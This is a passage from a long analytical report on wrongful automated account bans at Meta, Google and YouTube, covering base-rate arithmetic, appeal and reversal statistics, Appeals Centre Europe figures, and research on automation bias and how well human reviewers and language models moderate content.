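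For that person, an individual appeal is still the best protection. It is also the only way to settle some questions of proportionality, because a sample can show that a platform's bans are usually justified but not whether a particular user deserved to lose their account. Griffin and Stallman largely accept this point by making an exception for account removals. Douek is more sceptical, and told Hendrix that people should use data to show that appeals to humans increase accuracy, since humans make plenty of mistakes too. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't address the case of a user who wants to explain facts that nobody at the platform has seen.

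Supervision also requires trust in whoever does the measuring. Ari Waldman, who reviewed Douek's work favourably for Jotwell, warns that compliance systems can become managerial exercises in which companies only appear accountable. Klonick cites research by Ethan Bernstein suggesting that factory workers may hide more of what they do when they are watched more closely, and suspects that audits and compliance reports could also end up being just for show. Klonick also objects to Douek's proposal for a government agency to oversee the "quality" of moderation, because that mandate is so vague that the agency could gain power over what citizens may say.

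Some of these risks are manageable. Skeadas and colleagues suggest that platforms publish their AI errors and how often they reverse decisions. Independent auditors could draw the samples themselves, so that the platform can't choose flattering cases. They could check whether bans followed the platform's own rules without judging whether those rules are good. In some cases they would need access to private messages and login records, which raises privacy problems.

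## How often automated bans are wrong and what appeals put right

Software that rarely makes mistakes can still ban more innocent people than guilty ones if the violation it looks for is rare. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 3 billion accounts, and 0.1% of them, or 3 million, have committed a serious violation. The software catches 95% of the guilty accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. If the platform closes every account the software flags, it makes 2.85 million correct bans and about 3 million wrong ones.

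The table shows what happens if the software gets better at sparing innocent users and nothing else changes.

| Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Right bans | Wrong bans | Share of bans that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.85 million | 3 million | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.85 million | 300,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.85 million | 30,000 | 1% |

The same software gets a much smaller share of its bans wrong where violations are common. If 500,000 of a million new sign-ups are spam, software with the error rates in the first row closes 475,000 spam accounts and 500 genuine ones, so about one ban in 1,000 is wrong. A platform can therefore be right about nearly all the accounts it closes as fake and still be wrong about many of the people it bans for child sexual exploitation, which few users commit. It can reduce wrongful bans by acting only on accounts with independent evidence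 against them, such as a report from another user.

### Meta's figures on its own mistakes

In the table's first row, 0.1% of innocent users lose their accounts, yet 51% of the bans are wrong. A company can choose which of these figures to advertise. Meta published both kinds for posts in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, but about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. According to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

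*A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog article, quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, as saying in January 2025 that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Particle.news reports that Meta's weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% by the third quarter. The share of removals that were wrong seems to have fallen much less, which suggests that Meta made fewer mistakes largely by removing fewer posts. Meta also disclosed that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what it called a very brief period.

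These figures don't show how many account bans are wrong. Under a strike system, an innocent user loses an account only after many mistakes, but even one mistake can bring forward a ban for someone who has broken the rules. If one strike in ten is wrong, the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, about 65% of users with ten strikes have at least one they didn't deserve. In practice errors probably cluster, because software that wrongly flags one picture by an art photographer is likely to flag the next. When a platform closes accounts after a single violation, one mistake is enough to get an innocent user banned.

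### The Meta bans of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them, often for child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, published that August, reports that more than 500 of them had contacted the broadcaster. Meta admitted in June that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?*, citing The Guardian, reports that Meta said incorrect suspensions had not increased.

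Many users blamed their bans on a child safety campaign. In July 2025 Meta announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. Around that time, the owner of a children's gym in California lost his business and personal accounts. *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (Woodrow, 2025) reports that Meta restored accounts and admitted its error after the TV station ABC7 intervened. This confirms that Meta made some mistakes, but not how many or whether the campaign caused them. ABC7 later sent Meta a list of about 70 accounts. Meta said it was working through them, then stopped answering, so ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored* could not report how many it had restored.

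A petition against the bans had more than 36,000 signatures when the BBC reported on it, nearly 56,000 by the end of January 2026 according to Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’*, and more than 65,000 in June according to WMAR-2 News. The petition shows that many people care about the issue, but nobody has checked how many signers lost accounts or whether they had broken a rule. Boston 25 also found more than 300 complaints about Meta in the Massachusetts attorney general's database for 2025, but that total was not limited to bans.

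Some independent evidence of false alarms in this area comes from a civil trial against Meta. CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations* reports that investigators testified there that AI systems were overwhelming law enforcement with false reports. Meta sent more than 2 million reports of suspected child exploitation to the responsible American clearing house in the third quarter of 2025. However, reporting a user to the authorities and banning an account are separate steps, and the testimony includes no error rate for either.

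Users report very different waits for a decision on their appeals. Eric Cunningham, a teacher in Chicago, told CBS News that Meta refused his appeal within minutes, and he concluded that no person had read it. He and another banned user paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises direct support, but said they got no help. CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* reports that a Calgary music producer was told to expect an answer in a day or two but was still waiting after about 130 days.

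The BBC reported the case of a former teacher in London, whom it calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May 2025 for child sexual exploitation, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that in June a human moderator checked the case and confirmed the violation. At the end of July Instagram restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, Instagram banned him again, and Facebook banned him for the first time. Facebook lifted its ban two days later, but Instagram's was still in place when the article appeared.

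The BBC reports that a Dutch shop owner got her accounts back after the broadcaster sent questions to Meta, but that Instagram suspended her personal account again five minutes later. This suggests that restoring an account does not always correct whatever triggered the ban.

#### What The New York Times and The Canadian Press found

For a July 2026 investigation, The New York Times asked Meta about five banned accounts, according to Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026), a Spanish version of the article. Meta said it had banned two by mistake and one for a legitimate reason. Hackers had taken over the other two and broken Meta's child safety rules, so Meta considered those bans correct, though it gave the accounts back. That makes two wrongful bans out of five if only Meta's admitted mistakes count, or four if the hijacked accounts count too. Five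 cases picked by journalists can't show how often Meta is wrong.

One of the mistakes involved Camille and Calvin Hanson, who teach English online from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta accused them of fraud. It rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not ask for another review. After the newspaper intervened, Meta reviewed the account again and found that it complied with the fraud rules.

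One of the hijacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Its owner, Athenia Rodney, lives in Atlanta. Shortly before the ban, Meta had warned her about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, so it already had evidence that someone else might be responsible. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success. She said sponsors who look up the group now find a page with 500 followers and suspect a scam.

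Summaries of the investigation make Meta's record look somewhat worse than the original does. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) leaves out the justified ban and says Meta banned an influencer again within days of restoring his account, whereas Infobae's version says weeks. It does include Meta's point that older AI tools had banned all five accounts, so the cases are weak evidence about the newer systems. A Meta spokesman said the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than employees and find 10% more violations. If employees were wrong in 10% of cases, the newer systems would still be wrong in 8.7%.

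Infobae also reports that some months after Meta announced in March that AI would do more enforcement, it laid off thousands of people, including employees who did this kind of work. The layoffs make it harder to believe Meta's promise that people will decide appeals against disabled accounts, but they don't prove that Meta has broken it. The Hansons' failed appeal came before the layoffs.

In September 2026 Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts. She told The Canadian Press that she could reach only chatbots, which could not solve the problem (*Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, 2026). SmarterArticles, citing the Canadian broadcaster CBC, adds that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never said which rule she was accused of breaking. She paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified and got another chatbot. Ault suspects an attempted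 hijacking because she found a record of unfamiliar logins. Meta has not publicly explained the ban, so her case can't yet be counted as a wrongful ban, though it is good evidence of how hard a ban can be to contest.

In May 2026 hackers exploited Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Infobae, so Meta has reason to be careful about whom its support tools let into an account. A chatbot that could reopen any banned account would attract hackers too. Meta could limit what such a chatbot can do and pass disputed cases to employees, which would protect users from hijackers while still letting them appeal to a person.

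### Google's mistaken suspension

On 28 November 2026 a developer known as Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account, and millions of people saw it. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Noah had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI tools.

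Google restored the account within a day. On 30 November it called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for signs of hijacking or abuse. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed that Antigravity had nothing to do with the suspension, according to IANS's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026). Noah later said he had left the account unused for some time and then activated a free trial someone had given him. Playtech's *Google i-a blocat contul din greșeală* reports that this combination appears to have set off the fraud alerts. Meta's AI caught the hijacking described earlier in a similar way. Software that acts on such combinations will catch more hijackers but sometimes lock out an owner who has come back after a long absence.

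Google said false positives are rare but gave no rate. It also began letting more users restore their accounts by confirming a code sent by text message. This suits suspected hijackings, because owners can often prove their identity in seconds without a reviewer. It would not help someone whom Google accuses of posting illegal images. Sharma notes that Noah had a viral post and could directly contact someone at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, while most people have only the appeal form.

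In another complaint that spread that weekend, Ed Andersen, also a developer, said that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone, which cut off his advertising income from YouTube. He did not say he had lost his whole Google account, but Elon Musk replied as though Google had suspended it. A count of wrongful suspensions based on social media posts would probably have included this case.

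### YouTube's dispute with creators

YouTube terminated 12 million channels in 2025, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns*, but did not say how many it restored on appeal. Most of the terminated channels were presumably spam, but in the autumn established creators began to report sudden terminations. One creator, Enderman, had more than 350,000 subscribers and said that an automated system had wrongly linked the channel to another that YouTube had already flagged.

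YouTube examined hundreds of public complaints and the channels behind them. In November 2025 it announced that most of its decisions had been correct and that it had found no widespread bug, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses wave of sudden channel bans*. A review of individual cases is more informative than a simple denial, but YouTube was judging its own decisions, the complaints were not a random sample, and "most" could mean 55% or 99%.

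YouTube and creators also disagreed about who reads appeals. On 8 November YouTube's support team told a creator who had been waiting since 1 October that people review appeals manually. Other creators said they had received rejections within minutes, according to PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight*. Both accounts could be accurate if YouTube's reviewers work very quickly or see only some appeals, but most users would not consider either of those manual review. Some creators got a provisional notice that YouTube would restore their channel, then lost it again hours later. Search Engine Journal describes a channel called Chase Car that won its case with a human reviewer, only for an AI system to overturn the decision months later.

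Under YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, creators have a year to appeal, and the number of appeals is limited. *Creator Handbook* puts the limit at one per channel. If YouTube applies that limit in practice, a creator who appeals immediately, before learning what the problem was, cannot appeal again.

The dispute continued in October 2026, when YouTube closed the channel of j0nathan, a French streamer with about 190,000 subscribers and more than 3,000 videos, over footage from a horror game. Almost three weeks later it restored the channel and the video and confirmed that he had broken no rule, according to PlayGround.ru's *YouTube восстановил канал стримера, удаленного из-за демонстрации геймплея Clive Barker's Hellraiser* (2026). By then the games site IGN had covered the case and he had contacted people he knew at YouTube or in the press, so it is hard to tell whether the ordinary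 appeal would have been enough.

### What the published appeal figures count

The largest totals for appeals come from the EU. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA), and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. The total combines account suspensions with removed posts and reduced visibility, so the 30% doesn't show how often platforms reversed suspensions. If suspensions were only 1% of the contested decisions, reversing all of them rather than none would raise the overall rate by only one percentage point.

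Some individual platforms' figures have the same problem. Tumblr's owner, Automattic, reports that the blogging site approved 42% of user appeals in the second half of 2025, counting content and account decisions together. Another 10% of appeals were duplicates, and excluding them raises the approval rate to 47%.

Appeals Centre Europe, the out-of-court dispute body, publishes separate figures for accounts. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which more than 5,000 fell within its remit. It had received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of these cases, and it disagreed with the platform in about 35% of those decisions.

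These are among the best public figures on suspensions, but they are of little use for judging the most disputed bans. The centre does not accept cases about child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation or copyright, so it would not have taken the cases of Ryan, Rodney or the owner of the Californian gym even if they had lived in the EU. It also asks only for the last post that led to the suspension, so it can judge whether that post broke a rule, but not whether the earlier strikes were right or whether the suspension was too harsh.

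When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. It made 7,378 such decisions in the year to March 2026, most of them about suspended accounts. Across all types of dispute, it sided with users in 59% of the cases it could examine. Including the default decisions raises that to 88%, although nobody looked at the content in those cases.

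Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%. A BBC article on the figures, republished by MyJoyOnline, says Meta virtually never replies, but the centre says platforms sometimes answer that they cannot find the content, or send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Either way, the user wins a decision that does not bind the platform, and the centre gets no consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

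The process can work when the platform cooperates. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech and sent the centre the post in question. The centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended restoring it and cancelling the strike. TikTok said it had complied. In another case, the centre upheld a Dutch user's suspension over a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's home.

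### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate, or the share of appeals that succeed, depends on how many bans are wrong, who appeals and how good the reviewers are. The earlier example of 10,000 bans, of which 200 are wrong, can produce very different reversal rates. In each row below, half of the wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers never reinstate a correctly banned user.

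| Share of guilty users who appeal | Justified appeals that reviewers accept | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | All | 394 | 100 | 25% |
| 50% | All | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 3% | One in five | 394 | 20 | 5% |

The true error rate is 2% in every row. The reversal rate in the last row is low because the reviewers are bad, but a platform could present that low rate as evidence that its bans are accurate. Instagram's first review of Ryan's case would have counted as a successful check on the software, although the company later apologised for the ban.

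Little is known about how many wrongly banned users appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Digital Services Act User Support Guide* notes that many people in the EU still don't know they have the right to appeal. Users whom a platform has accused of a serious crime have a strong reason to appeal, but some may be too ashamed or frightened to draw attention to the accusation.

Platforms also reverse bans for reasons other than a mistake in applying the rules. Meta restored Rodney's account while maintaining that the ban was correct. A platform may reopen an account because a journalist asked, the rule has changed, or the owner has now confirmed their identity. If Google doesn't count suspensions that users resolve by text message as appeals, its expanded verification could also lower the number of recorded appeals without making its software more accurate.

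Restorations after press inquiries are the hardest to interpret. Meta has restored accounts after questions from the BBC, The New York Times and several local television stations, a route most users don't have. These cases are weak evidence of how often bans are wrong, because journalists choose sympathetic cases and a company may find it easier to restore one account than to defend a ban in public. They are better evidence about appeals. When Meta rejects an appeal and later admits that the ban was a mistake, as it did with the Hansons, the appeal has clearly failed.

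A more useful figure would be the share of all bans that were reversed because they were wrong. In the table's first row, that is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The true error rate is at least this high, because the figure leaves out wrongful bans that users never appealed or that reviewers wrongly upheld. For outsiders to calculate it, a platform would have to publish its total number of bans for each kind of violation and the reasons for its reversals.

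### What random audits would show

An audit of randomly chosen bans would include people who never appealed. Suppose experts examine 2,000 closed accounts, leaving out fake accounts that the platform caught at sign-up, and find that 100 of the bans were wrong. Of those 100 users, 40 had appealed and 15 had got their accounts back.

The platform would then know that about 5% of these bans were wrong, give or take one percentage point, and that its appeals had corrected only 15% of the mistakes. Sixty of the wrongly banned users never appealed, which suggests that the notices were poor or that people couldn't reach the appeal form. Reviewers wrongly rejected appeals from another 25, so hiring more of the same reviewers might not help much. The platform could not distinguish these two problems using the reversal rate alone.

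The result would still depend on who judges the sample and what they see. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrote that the measured amount of nudity and violent content had risen largely because better training had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Measured error rates could shift for the same reason. Meta has also started to use AI to measure how common violations are. If it used similar models to audit bans, they might make the same mistakes as the software they were checking.

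Auditors should record hijacked accounts separately from other mistakes. Otherwise Meta could count Rodney's ban as correct while she counted it as wrong, and two honest audits of the same cases would produce different error rates.

Meta says it regularly audits bans made under its policy on dangerous organisations. In late 2025 it also promised an ongoing review of banned accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly to make sure it was not enforcing rules that no longer existed. Its report gives no results from the audits or the review.

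Bans for child sexual exploitation would be the most valuable to audit but also the hardest, because the law severely restricts who may look at the images. Outside auditors could still check, without seeing the images, whether the software had matched a file that people had already confirmed as illegal or a classifier had flagged a new picture. A match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's prediction about a family photograph. Auditors could also check the login records to see whether the upload came from a device the owner had used before.

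## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

A human reviewer protects users from wrongful bans only by disagreeing with the software when it is wrong. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, suggests that reviewers will often fail to do this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

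### How people respond to wrong advice

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, ran an experiment that resembles content moderation. They showed 450 people in Germany a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and asked them to report the illegal ones and select the provision of German criminal law each one broke. Some participants worked alone. Others saw either a single AI suggestion with a short justification or arguments for and against several provisions. The AI's advice was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

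These participants were laypeople, but an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that expertise offers only partial protection against being misled. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The table shows how often people in both experiments gave the right answer.

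| Who received the advice | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, one suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Laypeople, arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Showing laypeople both sides of the argument helped them a great deal when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, they took about half a minute longer to decide, and their slightly lower accuracy could be due to chance. However, the arguments did not improve their written reasons, and there is no evidence that seeing both sides led to milder penalties. When the AI proposed too broad a provision, over 80% of participants chose a severe measure with either kind of advice. An interface that helps a reviewer find the right rule may therefore not make penalties more proportionate.

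People also defer to wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of its label. Someone hearing an appeal who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the ban may be as easily misled as someone who sees the software's score.

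Some errors are much harder to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people compare figures supposedly extracted by an AI with tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could not recognise without understanding the rules for the task. Account bans depend heavily on judgements open to the second kind of error, such as whether a rule on threats covers a quotation.

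Beck and colleagues also told half the participants that the most accurate 10% would receive a small bonus, which made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. Reviewers will probably overturn fewer bans if a platform lets them approve a ban with one click but requires them to write a paragraph to overturn it.

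Platforms often send people the cases that their software classifies with low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on 122 items, of which the AI had got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI had got right. On the items it had got wrong, where people needed to correct it, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

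People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A reviewer who did this with bans would leave guilty users on the platform, which may expose their victims to further harm.

The most encouraging result comes from a study of court cases. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students to review debt cases in which a creditor asks to win because the debtor has not responded. The court sees only one side's documents, like a reviewer who decides on a ban without hearing from the user. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with files averaging about 55 pages, and checked seven legal requirements. Half had an AI assistant that quoted the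 passages behind each recommendation.

The students with the assistant got about 94% of the requirements right, compared with 88% for those without it, and they worked about a quarter faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted some that they would probably have noticed unaided. They did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but that difference may be due to chance. The task suited this kind of help, because a student can check a quoted date much faster than they can find it in the file. Reviewers may be able to check quoted login records in a hijacking case just as easily, but they can't tell whether a joke was a threat just by checking that it was quoted correctly.

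### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws and policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 of these policies and found that they rarely cited evidence for this assumption. Some only restrict decisions made entirely by software. Others stress that officials must be free to overrule the software, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining the term.

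Green argues that none of these versions of human review works reliably. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges overruled risk-assessment software, but often to detain defendants it had recommended for release. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted even when people were trained and told to verify the output.

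If oversight fails, a rule that requires it can make matters worse. According to Green, such a rule reassures the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and it shifts the blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work. Similarly, a platform whose software falsely accuses users of child exploitation could defend the software by pointing out that a person approved every ban.

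Green proposes fixing or abandoning any algorithm that needs frequent correction. A government agency that still wanted people to oversee an algorithm would have to publish evidence that they can do so, then obtain public approval. Platforms could do part of this by adding known mistakes to reviewers' queues and publishing how many the reviewers catch. The results would also provide a value for r in the earlier cost comparison, where r is otherwise largely a guess.

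Green's evidence predates today's language models and mostly concerns governments. The law students' results suggest that people can check AI well under good conditions, and the Michigan fraud cases suggest that poor oversight may still be better than none. But the warning about false reassurance applies to any platform that advertises human review without measuring whether it works.

### When people and AI do better together

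*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). The losses came from decision tasks, in which people choose among fixed options, as a reviewer does when deciding on a ban.

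Whether people improved on the AI's accuracy depended largely on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

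Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. As of October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, and results varied widely between experiments.

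If this pattern holds for bans, a platform whose software is already more accurate than its reviewers would lose accuracy by letting them overrule it. Dividing the work might avoid this loss. *AutoAnalysis* reports that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. For example, software could count violations and check login records while a person judged what the user meant. The finding is exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

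Overall accuracy is also an incomplete measure for bans, because it counts a wrongful ban and a missed offender as equally bad. Suppose software flags 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to innocent users. If it bans all 1,000, 90% of its decisions are right. If a reviewer then clears 60 of the innocent users but also 90 of the guilty ones, only 87% of the decisions are right, but wrongful bans fall from 100 to 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the 90 guilty users do next.

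### Language models compared with moderators

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional moderators with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 on 1,500 videos that some advertisers might want to avoid. The professionals were more accurate, but those models are now well out of date.

Meta is already replacing human reviewers with newer language models that it says are more accurate. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times, the models have replaced people in half of all review requests. Meta expects them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. Some employees say the change is happening too fast and that Meta doesn't measure performance well enough, which Meta disputes. The models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions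 on appeals, so they may make some of the same mistakes as reviewers, which would make reviewers less useful for catching the models' errors.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with the social network Bluesky's moderation system, which combines software and human moderators. Two researchers labelled each of 4,000 posts under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60, while Bluesky's system scored 0.22. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, with recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that get flagged.

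Gemini's higher F1 score does not make it the safer choice for imposing bans, because 45% of the posts it flagged were acceptable, whereas Bluesky's system raised no false alarms. Gemini did find more of the rule-breaking posts, 67% compared with 12%. These percentages are rough because only 27 of the random posts broke the rules. The study also doesn't show that models moderate better than careful people, because careful people supplied the answers used to score the models.

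About 95% of a model's decisions stayed the same when Majumdar and colleagues changed how much of the policy they gave it. Different models also usually agreed with each other, but one sometimes classified a post as rude when another applied an exception and classified it as acceptable. A user's penalty could therefore depend on which model the platform used. Human moderators also disagree with each other, and a single model at least applies the same tendencies to everyone.

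Context remains difficult for some models. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined posts in which people use a slur their own group has reclaimed. Even systems that were reasonably good at recognising this use tended to treat the posts as hateful. WildGuard, a model built for safety screening, almost never recognised it. Someone who often uses a reclaimed word could collect many undeserved strikes.

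In the largest of these studies, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted on one day in September 2022. Every classifier they tested either flagged many harmless tweets or missed much of the hate speech. GPT-5.1 found most of the hate speech, but also flagged many harmless tweets. The classifiers did especially badly in non-European languages. Newer models may do better, but even the annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as hate.

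Tonneau and colleagues conclude that AI should rank posts and people should decide what to do with them. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the software scored highest, so reviewers could find many of them without reading everything. But reviewers must be able to read the language a post is written in. In a simulation based on Twitter's reported numbers of moderators, English, French and German users got meaningful protection, while posts in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained practically unmoderated.

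All of these comparisons concern single posts or videos. None of the studies described here tested whether people or AI are better at deciding whether to close a whole account, based on its strike history, its login records and the user's explanation. The debt cases come closest in form, since the students had to assess a complete file, but they did not have to choose a proportionate penalty. A model that recognises hate speech better than people do might be worse at predicting whether a month's suspension would change someone's behaviour, or it might be better because it can read ten years of posts.

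### What a good review needs

Reviewers need enough time to read the file. Lawyers at the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied spend about four minutes on each debt case, while the trained assistants who labelled the cases for the study took about 14. In a random sample of 92 cases, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to require rejection. Students without AI help, who had up to ten minutes and a checklist, rejected eight of 11 cases with defects that serious. Some of that difference may be due to the checklist.

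Moderators also have to apply long rules. Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's content policies, which would take nearly two hours to read. A moderator with 30 seconds to decide a case has little chance to check an unfamiliar exception, and will probably rely on memory or on the software's suggestion.

The reviewer should also see more than the flagged post. In the Oversight Board's *How best to ensure due process and fairness* (2026), a collection of public comments, one contributor asks Meta to consider an account's age, its past compliance and any earlier appeals that succeeded. Successful appeals are especially useful. If the software has wrongly flagged a photographer's work three times, a fourth flag on a similar picture is weaker evidence of a violation than it would be without that history.

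Some evidence supports the earlier suggestion that reviewers should form their own view before they see the software's verdict. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake of their own 29 times. The 7% isn't comparable with the radiologists' figure, because the 560 assessments include ones in which the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made their errors larger.

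Training should focus on the errors that people rarely catch, such as those they can spot only if they understand the rules. Managers also need to set targets that don't penalize reviewers for being careful. If a platform counts only cases per hour, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on a suspected hijacking will look unproductive. One who overturns many bans may look unreliable if managers treat the software's decisions as correct. Formal power to overrule the software is of little use under those conditions, and as Green points out, people with that power don't always use it well.

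Some reviewers also have to look at violence, abuse and hatred all day. *HateBuffer* (2025) proposes protecting moderators by modifying hateful posts before they read them. This could work well for a first check, but a reviewer may need the exact words before closing an account, because even a slightly softened threat can read like an insult. Shorter shifts and psychological support could help reviewers without changing the evidence.

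The companies are meanwhile cutting the staff who would have to do this. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that TikTok planned to cut 300 jobs in Dublin in July, mostly in trust and safety, and that 720 more were at risk at a contractor that moderates content and trains AI. A smaller team could still review account bans well if software handled the routine posts. But if the team shrinks faster than its caseload, each reviewer will have less time per case.

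### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

If software eventually made fewer mistakes than any reviewer, even about irony and hijacked accounts, human review would no longer be justified as a way of catching errors. There might still be other reasons to involve a person.

Accountability is one reason to involve people, since someone should answer for a ban, but it doesn't necessarily require a reviewer for each case. A senior manager who chose the system and its thresholds has far more control over the outcome than a moderator, and is harder to scapegoat. Accountability justifies having a person decide each case mainly when that person has real discretion, such as the power to spare an account that the rules would normally close.

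Users also want someone to hear them. This is partly about accuracy, since an explanation may contain new facts, which AI can take into account. But some users don't dispute the facts and ask for mercy instead. For example, someone who threatened a neighbour on the night of a relative's death, and has since apologised, might ask to keep an account full of the relative's messages. A language model could weigh the request and might even be more generous than a tired moderator. But better performance will not settle the philosophical question of whether it can show mercy or only produce the same result.

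Green also argues that treating someone fairly requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, because algorithms follow predetermined rules and can't adapt to unusual cases. This objection was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because language models can respond to circumstances that nobody listed in advance, though it is often unclear why they gave a circumstance a particular weight.

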